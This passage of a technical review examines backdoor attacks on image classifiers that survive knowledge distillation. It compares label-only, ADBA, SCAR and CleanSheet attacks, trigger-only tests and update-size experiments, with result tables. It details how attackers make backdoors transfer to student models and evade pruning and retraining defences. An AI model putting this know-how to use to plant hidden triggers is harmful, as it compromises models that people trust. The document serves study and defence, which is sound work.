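| Dataset and attack | Teacher | Student, standard | Student, different architecture | Student, CINIC-10 | Student, CIFAR-9 setting |
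|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label-only | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 98.9% | 28.4% | 30.4% | 81.8% | 11.7% |
| GTSRB, label-only | 96.2% | 85.3% or 99.3% | 100.0% | Not tested | 99.9% |
| GTSRB, clean-label | 98.5% | 8.6% | 4.6% | Not tested | 2.8% |

The label-only attack transferred almost completely. For standard distillation on GTSRB, the first version of the paper gives 85.3%, while *RSBA*, a different version, gives 99.3% for the same teacher success rate. Both figures are far above the 2.6% that the most successful older attack achieved in that setting, but the discrepancy is another reason to want an independent replication.

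In the CIFAR-9 experiment, the student had no airplanes to learn from but still classified 99.0% of triggered images as airplanes. It must have learned the airplane class from the teacher's outputs on other objects. High-variance images would be the clearest examples, because the teacher had learned to label them as airplanes whatever they showed.

The clean-label attack transferred poorly except on CINIC-10, possibly because the teacher learned the rule from images whose objects were hard to recognise. A natural high-variance photograph of a dog still clearly shows a dog, so the teacher may label it correctly and give the student little sign of the backdoor. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation. It fell by about half a percentage point under the clean-label attack and by 1.4 points under the label-only attack, so the clean-label teacher probably made fewer mistakes that could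 pass the backdoor on.

CINIC-10 may have helped because it is larger and more varied, and includes more images with very high variance. To check, an experimenter could count the high-variance images in each dataset and measure the probability the teacher assigns to the target class on those images. Without these measurements, the difference between 28.4% and 81.8% remains unexplained.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the decrease but conclude that statistical features can make a backdoor robust to distillation. The results support that conclusion for the label-only attack. The clean-label attack's 2.8% to 8.6% on GTSRB would be little use to an attacker, so using variance as the trigger is not enough, and the teacher also has to apply the rule to clean images.

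Liu and colleagues found that the label-only backdoor also survived fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons with little activity on clean images. Attack success stayed high as they removed more neurons. If ordinary high-variance images activate the neurons behind the backdoor, fine-pruning will tend to leave those neurons in place.

### How much the trigger does alone

A strong change of contrast might make even an untampered network choose the target class. Liu and colleagues do not report an attack success rate for their clean networks, which would show how often the trigger alone has this effect.

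This possibility matters because ordinary datasets can already link image properties to particular labels. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to certain labels, using statistical controls to exclude chance correlations. The remaining patterns changed models' predictions in predictable ways across architectures, although nobody had planted them.

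*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found similar transfer. The researchers used 100 images to construct triggers that worked on three untampered ImageNet networks. The triggers also worked on other architectures, though one type did slightly worse on three of the networks. The researchers concluded that the dataset is an important cause of these vulnerabilities, probably because different networks learn the same misleading low-level features from it. A teacher and a student trained on the same images could therefore share a weakness that distillation did not transfer.

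The clean-label results give a rough estimate of how much high variance alone could contribute to attack success. If both attacks raise the variance by similar amounts, the clean-label students are tested on nearly the same trigger but have learned much less of the backdoor. The attack's success rates on these students after standard distillation were 28.4% on CIFAR-10 and 8.6% on GTSRB, so high variance alone probably accounts for no more than that. The label-only attack's 99.5% on CIFAR-10 would then be mostly due to the backdoor. But if the label-only attack uses a stronger trigger, this comparison underestimates the effect of the trigger alone. Testing the trigger directly on a clean network would give better evidence.

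### Mistakes on high-contrast photographs

The label-only attack makes the classifier worse on some ordinary images. The network cannot distinguish high variance added by an attacker from high variance caused by strong sunlight in a photograph. If it has learned the rule well, it should assign both kinds of image to the target class.

The expected cost is easy to estimate. When the attacker relabels 2% of CIFAR-10, about 2% of clean test images should also lie above the threshold. An untampered network classifies 86.1% of images correctly, and about nine tenths of images belong to classes other than the target. If the backdoored network misclassifies all such images above the threshold, clean accuracy should fall by:

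0.02 × 0.861 × 0.9 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The measured drop was 2.2 points. With 0.5% relabelled, the estimated and measured drops were both 0.4 points. On GTSRB, relabelling 1% reduced accuracy by 0.2 points, much less than expected from this reasoning. The network probably still recognised many of the naturally high-variance signs, though differences between training runs can also affect such small drops.

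A small drop in average accuracy can hide a very high error rate on the affected images. A developer who checked only overall accuracy might accept a fall from 86.1% to 84.7%. Sorting the test images by variance could reveal that most of the new errors are on high-contrast images and that the network gives them all the same label. For the same reason, comparing a teacher's outputs with trusted labels could expose the attack before distillation.

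The attacker therefore faces a trade-off. The backdoor reaches the student through the teacher's mistakes on clean images, which also lower clean accuracy. Relabelling fewer images reduces this loss of accuracy, but on GTSRB, cutting the share relabelled from 1% to 0.5% also lowered attack success in the teacher from 96.2% to 64.1%.

A better choice of feature might ease this trade-off. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, report that existing label-only attacks often relabel so many images that clean accuracy drops noticeably. They use a generative network to find natural features that are easy to distinguish from the rest of the data. A classifier can learn such a feature from very few examples, and their attack lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. They tested it on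 six datasets and four kinds of task, including segmentation, where a model labels each part of an image. But a feature that is rare in the teacher's training data might also be rare in the student's, which could make the backdoor harder to pass on.

### Limits the authors acknowledge

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could filter out training images with unusually high values of common statistics. This would be simple for the label-only attack on variance, since the relabelled images are exactly those above the threshold. The filter would also discard legitimate high-contrast pictures, so the classifier might recognise such pictures less well.

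They argue that an attacker could avoid the filter by using a less obvious statistic, such as one based on the image's spatial frequencies or on pixels at a few chosen locations. A defender who does not know which statistic to check would have trouble finding the affected images.

Both alternatives could be less stable than variance. If the statistic uses only a few pixel locations, flipping or shifting the image puts different pixels there. Blurring or resizing changes fine spatial frequencies, while a feature based on coarse frequencies might be harder to alter without a visible change. Liu and colleagues suggest these alternatives but don't test whether they survive augmentation or distillation, so the published success rates apply only to variance and the variance-to-mean ratio.

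They also say that the trigger needs better visual concealment. A moderate increase in contrast can look like ordinary photo editing, but a stronger one washes out bright areas and turns shadows black. The attacker must push the image's variance above the threshold to activate the backdoor, so low-contrast photographs need the largest increase. For example, a foggy scene with a quarter of the threshold variance needs its contrast doubled just to reach the threshold.

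## Optimised triggers and whether they are backdoors at all

An attacker can also design the trigger by optimisation. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2021) first applied this approach to distillation, with an attack called ADBA. It achieves high success rates in students, but later experiments suggest that its trigger would fool most students even if nobody had tampered with the teacher.

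### Rehearsing the distillation

The attacker does not know which student the victim will train, so ADBA distils a stand-in student from the teacher, as the victim would. The attacker adjusts the teacher and the trigger together until the trigger works on both the teacher and the stand-in.

*Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* reports average success rates of 95.92% on MNIST, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on GTSRB, across students with several architectures. Under varied distillation conditions, the averages were 91.72% on MNIST and 92.37% on CIFAR-10. The attack also converged fairly quickly, after 50 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 70 on GTSRB, compared with almost 200 for ordinary training.

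An attack that optimises its trigger can succeed in two ways. The teacher's outputs on clean images can change so that the stand-in learns from them to respond to the trigger. Or the trigger can change until it resembles something that any network trained on such images associates with the target class, in which case the stand-in does not need to learn anything unusual from the teacher. A high success rate on the stand-in could result from either.

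### One pattern for every image

The second possibility is plausible because ordinary networks have weaknesses of this kind. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single faint pattern can make a well-trained network misclassify most natural images. A pattern v is a universal adversarial perturbation for an untampered classifier f₀ if:

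Pr( f₀(x + v) ≠ f₀(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is a small number, and ε limits the size of the pattern so that people hardly notice it. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns whose norm was at most 4% of the image's norm changed the predicted label about 80% or more of the time.

A simplified classifier helps explain how one pattern can affect so many images. Suppose the target class's lead over the correct class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x, which is negative for a correctly classified image. Adding the pattern changes it to:

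w · (x + v) = w · x + w · v

The last term is the same for every image. If it is large enough to make the lead positive for most images, the classifier assigns those images to the target class. Real networks are not linear, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that different parts of a network's decision boundary are geometrically related, so one direction can push many images across it.

Such patterns can also work on networks other than the one used to make them, although their success rate varies greatly. In *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two classic methods on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 networks. The patterns produced the attacker's chosen label only 30.1% and 38.0% of the time on average.

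The same study introduced CleanSheet, which looks for features of the target class that different networks learn in common. For elephants, these might include ears and tusks. Its triggers had an average success rate of 98.7% on 18 untampered CIFAR-10 networks. In one test where the attacker and the victim shared no training images, the trigger still succeeded 93.9% of the time. The study calls the weaknesses that CleanSheet exploits "natural backdoors", although nobody planted them.

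### The trigger-only test

A trigger-only test separates a planted backdoor from a natural weakness by applying the trigger to a model with no backdoor. Wang and Zhao measure how much the trigger increases the share of images that the model assigns to the target class:

gain = Pr( f(x ⊕ t) = c ) − Pr( f(x) = c )

They call a trigger weak if its gain on an untampered model is at most about ten percentage points. The gain is measured over all test images, including those already in the target class, so it cannot exceed about 90 points on CIFAR-10.

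Wang and Zhao wrote their own version of ADBA because its code was not public. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with ordinary response-based distillation. The untampered students learned from an untampered teacher.

| Network | Trigger alone on untampered network | Full ADBA attack | Clean accuracy, untampered | Clean accuracy, ADBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 teacher | 94.4% | 97.6% | 90.6% | 73.8% |
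| MobileNet-V2 student | 95.6% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 80.3% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 student | 95.3% | 94.3% | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-121 student | 96.4% | 95.6% | 91.2% | 80.7% |

The trigger fooled all three students more often when nobody had tampered with their teacher. Wang and Zhao also tried feature-based and relation-based distillation. Across all nine combinations of student and method, the trigger alone had an average success rate of 94.3%, compared with 92.7% for the full attack. Tampering with the teacher therefore didn't make the attack on the students more successful overall, and it lowered the teacher's clean accuracy by 17 points.

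Much of the lost accuracy seems to come from a general bias toward the target class. The trigger succeeded 97.6% of the time in the ADBA teacher, but its gain was only 71.3 points, which implies that the teacher assigned about 27% of clean images to the target class, although that class makes up only 10% of the test set.

Wang and Zhao's version comes close to ADBA's main result, as its three students in the table average 93.8%, compared with the published 94.79%. A flawed reimplementation might still explain the low clean accuracy, but it would not easily explain why the trigger works on networks that never learned from an ADBA teacher.

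However, when a trigger alone succeeds about 95% of the time, a real backdoor can raise the success rate only slightly. The CIFAR-10 results show that ADBA's trigger does not need a backdoor, but they cannot rule out a backdoor in the teacher.

### Making the trigger fainter

Wang and Zhao repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with increasingly strict limits on the trigger, because a weaker trigger leaves more room for a backdoor to make a difference. Each row of the table shows a separate attack with MobileNet-V2 students.

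| Trigger's gain on untampered teacher | Attack success, ADBA teacher | Student, response-based | Student, feature-based | Student, relation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.1 points | 97.6% | 91.6% | 92.6% | 89.8% |
| 71.4 points | 93.1% | 86.2% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| 55.3 points | 90.8% | 76.2% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.0 points | 8.1% | 6.7% | 19.0% | 11.4% |

In the last row, the trigger no longer works on the untampered teacher, and its success rate in the response-based student falls to 6.7%. Wang and Zhao conclude that ADBA depends on the trigger's adversarial effect. However, the trigger also succeeded only 8.1% of the time in the ADBA teacher, so the teacher had no working backdoor to pass on. The result therefore does not show whether ADBA could transfer a working backdoor whose trigger has no adversarial effect.

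Such triggers exist. A plain white patch had a gain of only 0.6 points on the untampered teacher, but it succeeded 98.5% of the time in a teacher that Wang and Zhao backdoored with their own method. Running ADBA's rehearsal with that patch held fixed would better test whether the rehearsal helps.

The third row offers some evidence of a real backdoor. The untampered teacher's gain of 55.3 points corresponds to an attack success rate of about 61%, while the ADBA teacher's students reached 76% to 83%. But judging by its success rate and gain, the ADBA teacher in that row assigned nearly 40% of clean images to the target class. Its students may have inherited this bias, which would raise their attack success rates even if they had not learned to recognise the trigger. Wang and Zhao do not report how often these students assigned clean images to the target class, so the cause of the difference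 is unclear.

The preference for the target class was much stronger on ImageNet-50, Wang and Zhao's 50-class subset of ImageNet, where the trigger alone had almost no effect. The ranges cover the three student architectures.

| Network | Trigger alone on untampered network | Full ADBA attack | Clean accuracy, untampered | Clean accuracy, ADBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.2% | 90.1% | 74.1% | 27.3% |
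| Students, response-based | 0.8–1.1% | 53.8–62.0% | 75.2–76.6% | 51.7–54.4% |
| Students, feature-based | 1.1% | 92.7–96.0% | 65.2–71.2% | 13.9–19.5% |
| Students, relation-based | 0.8–1.4% | 80.6–85.0% | 75.6–76.1% | 29.8–31.5% |

The difference between 1.2% and 90.1% does not prove there is a backdoor. The trigger added only 17.6 points in the ADBA teacher, so the teacher must have assigned more than 70% of clean images to the target class without it. By the same calculation, the feature-based students did so for about 80% or more. Most of the apparent success comes from classifiers that assign almost every image to the target class, and anyone who checked their accuracy would reject them.

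One possible explanation is that the trigger was too faint for the teacher to recognise reliably. If training cannot separate triggered images from clean ones, it can still raise attack success by making the teacher more likely to assign both to the target class. Wang and Zhao limited the trigger's pixel values to about 3% of the full range, while the strictest limit in the original ADBA experiments was 10%. ADBA's published averages also do not include ImageNet. The ImageNet-50 results are therefore evidence against using a very faint ADBA trigger, but a more visible one might do less damage to the teacher.

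The strict limit does not weaken the CIFAR-10 finding. A stronger trigger would probably fool untampered networks even more often.

### A backdoor the teacher does not show

*Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports an attack called SCAR, in which students acquire a backdoor that their teacher does not show. Wang and Zhao suspect that SCAR's trigger is also a universal adversarial perturbation, and that the attack mainly hides the trigger's effect in the teacher.

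They tested a simplified version of SCAR instead of the full method, which takes nearly 21 hours on a high-end graphics card for one CIFAR-10 teacher. To reduce that time, they left out the most compute-intensive stage. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10 at four trigger strengths. The weakest trigger could change each pixel by about 3% of the full range, and the strongest by four times as much.

| Trigger strength | Gain on untampered teacher | Attack success, altered teacher | Student, response-based | Student, feature-based | Student, relation-based |
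|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 14.4 points | 1.3% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 2× | 69.7 points | 1.4% | 32.5% | 34.0% | 29.9% |
| 3× | 88.0 points | 1.5% | 61.2% | 67.1% | 68.5% |
| 4× | 89.8 points | 1.5% | 87.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |

With response-based distillation, the attack success rate on the student rose from 4.5% with the weakest trigger to 87.1% with the strongest. It exceeded 50% only when the trigger already fooled the untampered teacher on nearly every image. When Wang and Zhao substituted a trigger that barely affects untampered networks, the success rates on the students fell to between 2.2% and 2.3%.

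The trigger had no effect on the altered teacher at any strength, so testing it on that teacher would not reveal the problem. A valid trigger-only test needs a separate network that the attacker has never tampered with.

These results support Wang and Zhao's explanation for the simplified attack, but they do not establish how the full SCAR attack works. At double strength, the trigger had a gain of 69.7 points on the untampered teacher but succeeded only about a third of the time in the students. The students may have learned some of the altered teacher's resistance, or their different architecture may have made them harder to fool. The stage that Wang and Zhao left out could also matter, and testing the full SCAR attack with the weakest trigger would show whether it adds anything.

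According to Wang and Zhao, SCAR failed completely when Chen and colleagues replaced its optimised trigger with a simple patch. Yet a simple patch can carry a backdoor through distillation, since Wang and Zhao's white patch succeeded 75.3% to 91.4% of the time in their student models. SCAR therefore seems to depend on its optimised pattern, though this does not prove that the pattern would work without SCAR.

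Neither group of original authors appears to have published a reply. CleanSheet predates the criticism, but it makes Wang and Zhao's account of ADBA more plausible because it shows that a pattern optimised on stand-in models can control unfamiliar networks that nobody has backdoored.

A trigger can also benefit from a planted backdoor and a natural weakness at the same time. When Wang and Zhao allowed their trigger's gain on an untampered ImageNet-50 teacher to rise from 6.7 to 21.3 points, its success in the response-based student rose from 42.8% to 88.8%. The ten-point threshold for a weak trigger is therefore a convention, and researchers should report the measured gain alongside it.

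### What cleaning a model cannot remove

Many backdoor defences try to remove the hidden association from the model's weights. If such a defence worked perfectly and changed nothing else, the result would behave like an untampered model f₀. The remaining attack success rate would then be:

Pr( f₀(x ⊕ t) = c, given y ≠ c )

In the trigger-only test on CIFAR-10, the result for Wang and Zhao's version of ADBA is 94.4% in the teacher. A defence could remove everything the attacker planted and still appear to have failed, because the remaining weakness comes from what networks normally learn about the images.

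CleanSheet is a direct example because its target networks never had a backdoor. Ge and colleagues retrained eight CIFAR-100 networks on a small set of clean images, a common way to weaken backdoors. The trigger's average success rate fell only from 95.1% to 85.6%, and it averaged 85.4% after neural attention distillation, a defence that realigns a network's internal features. The features that CleanSheet exploits help the network recognise the target class, so retraining on clean images does little to remove them.

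Wang and Zhao accept that ADBA and SCAR may resist such defences better than their own attack, but they consider this resistance misleading. It may show only that the defences were designed for a different problem. A fair test of a defence compares the cleaned model's attack success rate with the trigger-only rate rather than with zero.

The distinction also affects how a practitioner can prevent the attack. Choosing a trusted teacher protects a student against a planted backdoor, but not against a pattern that fools untampered networks, because an attacker with such a pattern does not need to publish a teacher. Preventing that attack requires changing the image before classification or training the network to resist such patterns. Lee and colleagues note that universal adversarial perturbations can be fragile to preprocessing and to a change of architecture, so such a trigger may survive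 distillation but fail when a user filters the image.

Wang and Zhao argue that attackers still have reason to prefer real backdoors, especially outside the laboratory, because a simple patch is easier to make than a finely computed pattern and can better survive printing, changing light and a camera. A physical test by Ge and colleagues, who printed 100 CIFAR-10 images with CleanSheet triggers and photographed them with a phone, partly supports this. The average success rate across ten networks was 68.2%, well below the digital result but high enough to be a threat.

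People may also notice a trigger without finding it suspicious. Ge and colleagues showed 20 volunteers images with CleanSheet triggers at several levels of transparency. Even when about 86% of the volunteers noticed the trigger, around 60% considered the images normal, often taking the pattern for a watermark, a reflection or poor image quality.

Wang and Zhao find similar optimised patterns in attacks on compressed, merged and image-generating models, and consider it debatable whether some of these are backdoor attacks. The same doubt may apply to Sun and colleagues' optimised trigger for contrastive learning. They list a 90.9% success rate for a network with no backdoor, which could be a real effect of the trigger alone rather than a misplaced entry.

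## Backdoors carried by the teacher's outputs on clean images

Wang and Zhao made a plain white patch work as a trigger in students whose training images never contained it, even though such a patch barely affects an untampered network. They attribute this to the way the teacher learned the trigger. They suppose that a backdoor learned gradually becomes mixed up with ordinary classification and slightly shifts the teacher's outputs on clean images, and that the student inherits this shift. They suppose that a backdoor learned abruptly stays separate from ordinary classification and barely changes those outputs.

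### Abrupt and gradual learning

A few large updates to a network's weights can build a detector for the trigger. Once the detector works, triggered images produce hardly any error, so further training does little to connect the trigger with anything else. Small updates can't build a detector so quickly. In Wang and Zhao's account, these updates gradually adjust features the network already uses. Those features also respond to clean images, so the target class's score on clean images changes too.

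If the teacher learned the backdoor gradually, its trigger detector would respond slightly to clean images that have something in common with the trigger. Those responses would affect the teacher's outputs, so a student that copies the outputs would learn a weak version of the detector.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the gradients of the backdoor task and the ordinary task are orthogonal. To a first approximation, an update that strengthens such a backdoor leaves the average error on clean images unchanged. But it could still raise the error on some clean images and lower it on others, so the model's outputs on those images may change.

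In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of backdoors in pretrained image models, a network learned the trigger quickly, with attack success passing 90% while clean accuracy was still near 20%. The better a network had learned the ordinary task alongside the backdoor, the more of the backdoor remained after fine-tuning on clean images, with a correlation of 0.54. But a fine-tuned network keeps many of its old weights, so this is only indirect evidence about distillation.

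*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* tested coupling more directly by training a network to use similar internal features for watermarked and ordinary inputs. The watermarks then survived attempts to copy the model, but the method slightly reduced accuracy and required 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. Extending it to complex tasks without a large loss of accuracy remained an open problem.

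### Equal teachers, unequal students

Wang and Zhao's main evidence comes from comparing CIFAR-10 teachers that differ only in the size of the updates used to add the backdoor. The students are MobileNet-V2 networks, and the last three columns give their attack success rates.

| Size of updates | Teacher, clean accuracy | Teacher, attack success | Student, response-based | Student, feature-based | Student, relation-based |
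|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 91.2% | 100.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 10 times smaller | 89.5% | 100.0% | 33.5% | 13.4% | 7.9% |
| 100 times smaller | 87.2% | 99.9% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The three backdoors look equally strong when tested only on the teachers. With the largest updates, however, the backdoor had no measurable effect on the students, since a similar trigger succeeds about as often on a student of an untampered teacher. The steady rise down each column is unlikely to be due to chance. When Wang and Zhao made the updates another ten times smaller, the attack success rate reached 98.5% on the feature-based students and 98.9% on the relation-based students, leaving little room for improvement.

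The comparison shows that update size matters but does not explain why. The teacher's clean accuracy fell by four percentage points from the first row to the last, so small updates also made it a worse classifier. Lower accuracy alone would not teach a student to respond to one particular pattern, but it could make the student easier to influence. A useful control would be a teacher that was backdoored with large updates and lost the same amount of accuracy for an unrelated reason.

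### An ordinary white patch

Wang and Zhao usually optimise their trigger to be faint and to have little effect on untampered networks. To check whether the attack needs such a trigger, they replaced it with a white 5 × 5 pixel square, which covers about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

After gradual training, the patch succeeded 98.5% of the time in the teacher. In the students, it succeeded 75.3% of the time with response-based distillation, 87.5% with feature-based distillation and 91.4% with relation-based distillation. The optimised trigger did better, at 97% to 99%, but the patch still produced a working backdoor, even though patches of this kind stop working in most distillation experiments.

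How the teacher learns the association may therefore matter more than what the trigger looks like. The experiments in which patches failed to transfer used different networks and patches, so testing a second teacher that learned the same white patch in large updates would strengthen the evidence.

Lee and colleagues offer a rival explanation, arguing that a backdoor reaches the student only if its pattern already occurs in clean images. The patch result does not refute this, because although a white square looks artificial, photographs with white backgrounds or bright skies contain similar patches. The two explanations may describe the same condition, which is that the detector has to respond to some clean images. An attacker can meet this condition by choosing a common pattern or by training a detector that responds to partial matches.

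### Varying the trigger

If a narrow detector prevents transfer, training the teacher on one exact pattern should lower attack success in the student even when the updates are small. Wang and Zhao tested this on ImageNet-50. They normally alter the trigger at random each time it appears in the teacher's training. When they kept it fixed, attack success in the response-based student fell from 72.6% to 27.6%, but in the teacher it only fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. They conclude that a teacher trained on a fixed trigger overfits to specific pixels.

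This result connects the failure of triggers under augmentation with their failure under distillation. A network that responds to only one arrangement of pixels stops responding when a crop or flip moves them. The backdoor also apparently stays out of the teacher's outputs on clean images, because no clean image contains that arrangement. Li and colleagues trained networks on altered triggers so that the backdoors would withstand image changes. This training also helps backdoors survive distillation, apparently because they then affect the teacher's outputs on clean images. However, LIRA and Narcissus withstood many image changes and still disappeared in distillation, so that tolerance is not sufficient. Varying the trigger also had a smaller effect on CIFAR-10.

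Making the trigger stronger has less predictable effects. On ImageNet-50, the response-based student's attack success was 72.6% with the faintest trigger, 42.8% with one twice as strong and 67.4% with one four times as strong. All three triggers succeeded at least 99.8% of the time in the teacher. Wang and Zhao suggest that a network can more easily separate a distinct trigger from ordinary features, which makes transfer less stable. That would explain the drop to 42.8% but not the rise to 67.4%, and on CIFAR-10 the stronger triggers transferred slightly better than the faint one. Differences between training runs may explain some of this variation.

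### Accuracy costs and uneven transfer

The table shows attack success in the students for every combination of teacher, student and distillation method in the main experiments. The last column gives the range of clean accuracy the three students lost compared with students of an untampered teacher.

| Dataset and teacher | Distillation | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | DenseNet-121 | Clean accuracy lost, in points |
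|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Response-based | 97.5% | 93.1% | 99.2% | 0.5–0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Feature-based | 99.0% | 89.1% | 99.9% | 1.5–2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Relation-based | 97.9% | 60.8% | 97.8% | 0.6–1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Response-based | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 1.1–1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Feature-based | 90.2% | 53.5% | 99.3% | 2.1–3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Relation-based | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 1.2–2.5 |
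| CIFAR-10, RegNetY | Response-based | 96.6% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 0.3–1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, RegNetY | Feature-based | 96.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 2.0–2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, RegNetY | Relation-based | 97.4% | 57.2% | 96.0% | 0.6–1.2 |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-34 | Response-based | 81.4% | 69.7% | 75.9% | 0.6–0.8 |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-34 | Feature-based | 97.1% | 98.5% | 91.9% | 1.9–2.5 |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-34 | Relation-based | 95.8% | 78.9% | 94.6% | 1.1–1.8 |

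The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in 27 of the 36 students. The lowest rate was 53.5%, compared with the 4.0% that the trigger alone achieved on the corresponding untampered student. ShuffleNet-V2 had the four lowest rates but also the highest rate with feature-based distillation on ImageNet-50, so its architecture does not protect it reliably. On ImageNet-50, response-based distillation passed on less of the backdoor than the other methods. The 81.4% there is higher than the 72.6% in the trigger-variation experiment because Wang and Zhao chose the poisoned images differently.

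The teachers lost between 1.8 and 3.2 points of clean accuracy. With response-based distillation, the students lost at most 1.2 points, presumably because they also learned from correct labels. A practitioner who downloads a teacher would have trouble noticing either loss, since they usually have no untampered version to compare it with.

An attacker who wants more reliable transfer has to accept lower clean accuracy. When Wang and Zhao poisoned more of the images, attack success in the response-based student rose from 96.0% to 98.4%, but the teacher's clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 84.0%. In the update-size comparison, the smallest updates left attack success in the feature-based student almost unchanged but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.1% to 80.4%.

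### Measured or inferred?

Wang and Zhao infer the shift in the teacher's outputs on clean images from what the students learn, rather than measuring it directly. In response-based distillation, the teacher influences the student only through those outputs. Wang and Zhao trained the students in the update-size comparison in the same way, so the difference between 3.6% and 97.4% must come from a difference in those outputs. How the outputs differ and why small updates produce that difference remain uncertain.

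The published figures allow a rough check of the teachers' predicted labels. As with the ADBA teachers, subtracting the trigger's gain from its success rate gives the approximate share of clean images that a teacher assigned to the target class. On CIFAR-10, where the target class makes up 10% of the test images, that share is about 10.9% for the ResNet-34 teacher, 12.4% for VGG-16 and 8.9% for RegNetY. On ImageNet-50, it is about 5.1% for a class that makes up 2%. Three of the four teachers therefore predicted the target class slightly too often, as expected under the hypothesis. The RegNetY teacher predicted it too rarely, but its backdoor still transferred, so transfer doesn't require the teacher to predict the target class too often overall. The RegNetY students probably learned the backdoor from smaller probabilities in the teacher's outputs or from a few particular images.

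Small probabilities can carry this kind of information. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students trained on a teacher's probabilities can learn facts that the teacher memorised but that are missing from the students' own training data. Wang and Zhao's backdoor transferred weakly at a temperature of 1, which also suggests that small probabilities matter.

Dubiński and colleagues, whose French-answering backdoor passed through number sequences, also ran a partly comparable experiment in which they trained a teacher language model to count letters. A student built on a different base model learned nothing from that teacher's unrelated answers, scoring 9.5% on letter counting compared with 9.3% for a control. Wang and Zhao's image backdoor, by contrast, passes easily from a ResNet to a MobileNet, so it probably does not depend on similar weights in the two networks.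 Their students train on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and different architectures tend to learn similar features from those.

A student may also match the teacher's outputs without acquiring its backdoor. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated the French experiment while varying how much of the network students could change. Students that trained only a small add-on to the weights acquired the backdoor, but those that trained all the weights did not, even though they matched the teacher's outputs just as closely. The experiment used a single teacher and only one run with full training, and Wang and Zhao's image students do acquire the backdoor. Still, the result suggests that a measured shift in the teacher's outputs would not by itself predict what a student learns.

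### An experiment to settle the question

The easiest way to test this hypothesis would be to repeat Lee and colleagues' channel measurement on Wang and Zhao's teachers. If the hypothesis is right, the channels behind the backdoor should be nearly inactive on clean images in the teacher trained with large updates and clearly active in the one trained with small updates.

Activity does not prove that the student learns from it, so a decisive experiment has to change the outputs. Wang and Zhao add the backdoor to a finished clean teacher, which makes a direct comparison possible. For each clean image, let the shift be:

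d(x) = target score from the backdoored teacher − target score from the clean teacher

An experimenter could test the hypothesis by subtracting d(x) from the backdoored teacher's target-class scores and distilling a new student from the corrected outputs. If the hypothesis is right, this student will not have the backdoor. Adding d(x) to the clean teacher's target-class scores should give a student a backdoor that its teacher never had. Shuffling the values of d(x) among the images would keep the average preference for the target class but break its connection with what each image shows. This should stop the transfer if the student copies a weak trigger detector, as the hypothesis implies. If the backdoor survived the subtraction, the scores of the other classes would have to be carrying it.

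A related intervention has worked on a small scale. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a digit classifier with three extra outputs that didn't represent any class. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, but it classified 55.3% of real digits correctly. The updates that matched the extra outputs pointed towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. The alignment was very slight, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but its effect accumulated.

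Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each update that helped with digits. If g is the gradient for distillation and h is the gradient for the hidden ability, the corrected gradient, used whenever g · h is positive, is:

g′ = g − ( g · h / ‖h‖² ) h

The student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, about the level of guessing. For a backdoor, h would be the gradient that makes the student more likely to assign triggered images to the target class. If removing that component stopped the transfer while the student still matched its teacher equally well, it would show that the backdoor builds up through a small, steady push during ordinary distillation. The test with d(x) would still be needed to show which outputs supply the push. The push may also behave differently in Wang and Zhao's setup, where the teacher and student have different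 architectures, than in Kitkana and Arora's, where they started from the same weights.

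## When the distillation data contain the trigger or parts of it

If a student can learn a backdoor only from its teacher's outputs on the distillation images, changing those images should change what it learns, even when the teacher stays the same. Hong and colleagues tested this almost directly by distilling one backdoored CIFAR-10 teacher on different sets of images. The teacher's trigger was a small grid pattern in the corner. The attack succeeded in the student 4.3% of the time after distillation on clean CIFAR-10 images, 96.9% with computer-generated images, and 99.6% with pieces of a single large photograph.

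The generator may have recreated the trigger by itself, because it searches for images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ most. These include triggered images, since the student starts without the backdoor. This doesn't explain the photograph result, because the teacher wasn't used to choose the pieces.

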